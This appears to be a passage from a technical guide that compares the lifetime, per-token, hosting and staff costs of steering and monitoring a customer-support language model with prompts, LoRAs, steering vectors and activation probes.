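| A new model supplies the probe's activations | Set the threshold again on recent labelled messages | The number of alarms jumps or drops on the day of the update |
| Any change that affects refunds | Repeat the simulated refund conversations | Customers quote a promise that staff never made |

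## Add up the cost over the life of the deployment

A control can cost almost nothing to run and still be expensive, because someone has to build it, test it and repeat much of that work whenever the model changes. Over the life of a deployment, the operator pays

total = set-up + (requests × cost per request) + (model updates × cost of rebuilding and retesting)

Each term includes the cost of computing, data and labour. Access also adds to the cost, because an operator who wants a steering vector usually has to run an open model herself.

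### Four controls over 360 days

The table applies the formula to the shop's million requests a day. It uses illustrative prices of $100 an hour for skilled staff, $3 an hour for a GPU, and $1 per million input tokens, or $0.10 per million if they are cached. The shop replaces its model every 90 days, which means three replacements in 360 days. The prompt, the LoRA and the vector all control tone, while the cascade checks for refund requests.

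| Control | Data | Computing for set-up | Labour to build and test | Each day | Each update | Total, 360 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, cached | $0 | $0 | $3,000 | $30 | $2,500 | $21,300 |
| Prompt, not cached | $0 | $0 | $3,000 | $300 | $2,500 | $118,500 |
| LoRA | $4,000 | $200 | $7,800 | $0 | $7,000 | $33,000 |
| Steering vector | $1,500 | $100 | $7,300 | $16 | $6,400 | $33,860 |
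| Probe cascade | $3,000 | $100 | $7,000 | $50 | $5,100 | $43,400 |

The prompt is 300 tokens long. The LoRA adds no running cost once engineers have merged it into the weights. The vector slows the server by 4%, which adds $16 to an assumed daily hosting bill of $360. The probe costs almost nothing to run, but it passes 50,000 exchanges of 1,000 tokens each to the more expensive check.

Computing is the smallest part of the set-up cost. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), preparing a steering method took about 15 minutes and no more GPU memory than running the model. That much computing would cost the shop less than a dollar. Most of the money goes to testing. The LoRA and the vector need more testing than the prompt because they can damage abilities unrelated to tone. Updates cost less than the first build because the shop can reuse its staff conversations and contrast pairs.

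### When training pays for itself

In the table, setting up the LoRA costs $9,000 more than setting up the prompt. In return, the shop no longer sends 300 tokens of instructions with every request. If F is the extra cost, N the number of requests a day, k the number of tokens saved per request and p the price per token, the shop recovers its money after

T = F / (N × k × p)

days. A million requests with 300 tokens each make 300 million tokens, which cost $300 a day at the full price and $30 at the cached price. The LoRA therefore pays for itself in 30 days or in 300. If the model lasts 90 days and the shop then has to redo everything, training saves $18,000 per model in the first case and loses $6,300 in the second.

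Reusing the data helps, but not enough, because a LoRA update still costs $4,500 more than a prompt update, and at cached prices the shop would need 150 days to recover that. Request volume matters just as much. A shop with 10,000 requests a day would save at most $3 a day, so it would need more than eight years to recover the first $9,000.

### Token prices in late 2026

Providers cache a prompt only above a minimum length. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists a minimum of 512 tokens for its current models, and OpenAI requires 1,024. A 300-token instruction on its own is never cached, so the shop pays full price unless it makes the prompt longer. The table compares the two options at published prices for a million requests a day.

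| Model | Input price per million tokens | Cached price | 300 tokens, not cached | Shortest cacheable prompt | Days to recover $9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $30 a day | $5 a day | 300 or 1,758 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $0.10 | $600 | $51 | 15 or 176 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $600 | $102 | 15 or 88 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $1,200 | $102 | 8 or 88 |
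| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $2,400 | $102 | 4 or 88 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $2,400 | $410 | 4 or 22 |

On all six models, the longer prompt is far cheaper. OpenAI gives a formula for the length at which padding starts to pay:

L = M × (r + (w − r)/N)

Here M is the minimum length, N is the number of requests, and r and w are the prices of reading a token from the cache and writing it there, each relative to the price of an ordinary token. With a million requests the second term is close to zero, so L is about M × r, which is 51 tokens on GPT-6.2 Sol and 26 on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The shop should fill the extra space with sample replies, which also help with tone.

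Shortening a prompt can raise its cost. Suppose the shop's prompt for Sonnet has 300 tokens on tone and 400 on returns. All 700 are cached and cost $70 a day. If the shop deletes the part on tone, the remaining 400 fall below the minimum for caching and cost $800 a day.

Savings also depend on how often a request's prompt is already in the cache. OpenAI keeps cached prompts on individual machines and warns that traffic above 15 requests a minute can spill over to other machines. The shop averages about 700 a minute. If a tenth of its requests missed the cache and were billed at the cache-writing rate of 1.25 times the full price, the average token would cost 0.17 of the full price instead of 0.05. On GPT-6.2 models, the shop must also put its instructions in the first developer message, because OpenAI appends text from the separate "instructions" field after the conversation and always charges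 the full price for it.

The shop can't buy the fine-tuning in the table's last column, because neither company offers it to new customers on any of these models. The nearest example is GPT-4.1, which existing OpenAI customers can train until January 2027. According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, training costs $25 per million tokens, so three passes over 3,000 conversations of 500 tokens come to about $113. But the fine-tuned model then costs $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, compared with $2 and $10 for GPT-6.2 Sol. If a typical request has 200 output tokens and 500 input tokens besides the instructions, the shop would pay $3,900 a day for the trained GPT-4.1, even without sending the instructions, and about $3,100 for Sol with a cached prompt.

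### Work per token

Adding a steering vector of 4,096 numbers at one layer takes 4,096 additions per token. A model with 7 billion weights does about 14 billion operations per token, since it multiplies by each weight once and adds the result. The vector therefore adds about 0.00003% to the arithmetic.

Papers often cite figures like this to show that steering is cheap. Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, objects that a prompt is nearly as cheap and publishes formulas to compare them. Wu, who also led the work on AxBench, gives the extra work per generated token from a prompt of x tokens as

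x(2dₖ + dᵥ) / (C(2dₖ + dᵥ) + 4H²)

where C is the number of tokens in the whole conversation, dₖ and dᵥ are the lengths of a key and a value, and H is the length of the residual stream. For a vector, the formula is H divided by the work of all L layers, and for a LoRA of rank r it is 2rH divided by the same amount.

The published results for vectors and LoRA follow from these formulas, but those for prompts don't. For 50 tokens in a 512-token conversation, the formula gives 0.014%, while Wu's table gives 0.20%. The formula also uses a key length of 64, which fits a single attention head, although a model of this size has dozens of heads in each layer. And 4H² covers only the attention weights, so it omits the second half of each layer, where most of the arithmetic happens.

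A fuller count includes 4H operations per layer for each earlier token, half to compare the query with the key and half to add up the values. The results below are based on 32 layers and 14 billion operations for the weights.

| Control | Tokens in conversation | Wu's table | Wu's formula | Fuller count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-token prompt | 512 | 0.20% | 0.014% | 0.18% |
| 50-token prompt | 16,384 | 0.008% | 0.014% | 0.12% |
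| 400-token prompt | 16,384 | 0.06% | 0.11% | 0.93% |
| Vector at one layer | 512 | 0.00019% | 0.00019% | 0.00003% |
| LoRA of rank 8 at one layer | 512 | 0.003% | 0.003% | 0.0009% |

Wu's main point still holds after the corrections. By the fuller count, a 400-token prompt adds about 0.9% to the work in a 16,384-token conversation and about 1.5% in a 512-token one, so an operator has little reason to choose a vector to save computing. But this applies only to cached prompts, because the formulas leave out the work of reading the prompt. Reading 300 uncached tokens takes about as much arithmetic as writing 300, so an uncached 300-token prompt adds about 43% to the work for a request with 500 other input tokens and 200 output tokens.

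### Measured speed

Steering slows a real server far more than the added arithmetic would suggest. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) added steering to vLLM and measured its speed with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one GPU. The vectors were all zeros, so every version wrote the same text. With many simultaneous requests and long replies, a vector at one layer reduced output from 7,563 to 7,244 tokens per second (4%). One vector at every layer reduced it by 6%, and three vectors at every layer reduced it by 9%. With short replies, the reductions were 10%, 12% and 19%.

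Most of this loss probably comes from the software. A fast server records the GPU operations for a token once, as a CUDA graph, and replays them without waiting for the main processor. An ordinary hook written in Python interrupts the replay. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plug-in that builds the steering step into the graph instead. In IBM's slides on an earlier version, *vLLM.hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026), a steering example took 2.71 seconds with the vector and 2.67 without it. The same steering took 25.1 seconds in Hugging Face's library.

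More elaborate steering methods can be much slower. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) reports that with HyperSteer, the hypernetwork that turns a description into a vector, the model takes 3.2 to 3.5 times as long to process the prompt but no longer to generate each token. The paper's own method recomputes its change for every token and takes 39% to 52% longer per token. Customers would notice a longer pause before the reply with HyperSteer and text that appears more slowly with the other method.

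Reading activations for a probe also adds more overhead than the probe's arithmetic. The residual stream of the 7-billion-parameter model is 8 kilobytes per token per layer at 16 bits per number. A server that generates 7,000 tokens a second and exports all 32 layers has to move 1.8 gigabytes a second off the GPU, compared with 57 megabytes for one layer. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that copies activations in the background. The system slowed batch jobs by 0.4% to 6.8% and live serving by about 6%.

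A probe that runs alongside the model can still slow it down. When Khatri tested a deliberately slow probe that needed 100 milliseconds per activation, its queue filled up and the model's output fell by 53%. The test used GPT-2 on an ordinary processor, so the percentage won't apply to a large server, but whenever a queue fills up, the system must either wait or skip tokens. A well-built monitor inside the model still adds less running time than a second model call. In Ko and Chen's example, a monitor that reads attention added 1%, while asking the same model to check the prompt added 9%.

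### Hosting the model

These slowdowns cost little compared with hosting. Suppose each request has 500 input and 200 output tokens. At $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, a rented model costs the shop $1,500 a day. If the shop hosts an open model instead, it must generate about 2,300 tokens a second on average and perhaps 7,000 at the busiest time. At 1,500 tokens a second per GPU, it needs five GPUs, which cost $360 a day at the illustrative price. An engineer who spends half her time on the servers adds $400 a day.

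Hosting costs $760 a day, compared with $1,500. But at the rates in Anthropic's *Pricing*, the same traffic costs $3,000 a day on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and $150 on Claude Haiku 5.5. If Haiku is good enough for customer support, the shop would pay about $600 a day extra to be able to add a vector, which is far more than the vector itself costs to build and run.

The choice of serving software affects the cost even more. According to Ko and Chen, vLLM supports LoRA without a plug-in, and it can export hidden states but not change them. The older steering library repeng, which runs on Hugging Face's software, generated 317 tokens a second in the EasySteer test, compared with 7,074 for EasySteer. An operator using repeng would need about 22 times as many GPUs, which would raise its daily cost from $360 to about $8,000.

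Large models also take more engineering. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes reading activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, across eight GPUs. To keep the work manageable, the company's engineers recorded the residual stream only at points where the GPUs had already combined their results. They also ran the model without CUDA graphs, which was acceptable because they needed activations only from the prompt. Steering the reply without CUDA graphs would slow down every token.

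### Different controls in one batch

A server processes many requests together because reading the weights from memory once for 50 customers is much faster than reading them 50 times. This works only if all 50 can use the same weights. Suppose the company behind the shop's assistant also serves 49 other shops, each with its own tone.

| Control | Storage for 50 tones | Can requests share a batch? |
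|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Cached keys and values for each prompt | Yes |
| Merged LoRAs or full fine-tuning | 700 gigabytes | No, each tone needs its own copy of the model |
| Separate LoRAs | 0.8 gigabytes | Yes, if the software supports it |
| Steering vectors | 0.4 megabytes | Yes, if the software can switch vectors by request |

These figures assume 7 billion weights at 16 bits and LoRAs of rank 8 on the four attention matrices of every layer. With 50 tones, merging the LoRAs starts to add overhead, so the company should keep them separate, even though this takes slightly more computation per token.

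A simple hook adds the same vector to everything in the batch, which would give all 50 shops the same tone. Ko and colleagues' plug-in lets each request override the vector, layers and strength, and *vLLM-lens*, another plug-in, can run different probes and vectors in the same batch. The shop needs per-request settings even for its own conversations if it wants to steer only those that a probe has flagged.

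### Staff time

The cascade costs $50 a day to run, but its false alarms cost more. In the earlier example, it sent staff about 490 messages a day that had nothing to do with refunds. If each takes three minutes of staff time at $25 an hour, the shop pays about $610 a day, or $220,000 over 360 days. It would be worth having an expensive model read the 850 or so flagged messages first. At $8 per million tokens, that costs about $7 a day, and removing half of the false alarms would save about $300 a day. The shop would have to check that the expensive model doesn't also dismiss real refund requests.

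Testing has a similar imbalance. To show with 95% confidence that the assistant promises at most one refund a day, the shop needs to test it on 60,000 refund requests and find no promises in the replies. Generating the replies costs about $90 at the illustrative prices, and a language-model judge can read them for about $40. A person who spends 30 seconds on each would need 500 hours, or $12,500, and would have to start again after each of the three model updates. The shop will therefore rely on the judge and pay people to read a sample. Reading a thousand replies takes a little over eight hours, but if the sample contains no promises, the shop can't use it to measure how many the judge misses. Staff should also write a few hundred replies that contain a promise and mix them in.
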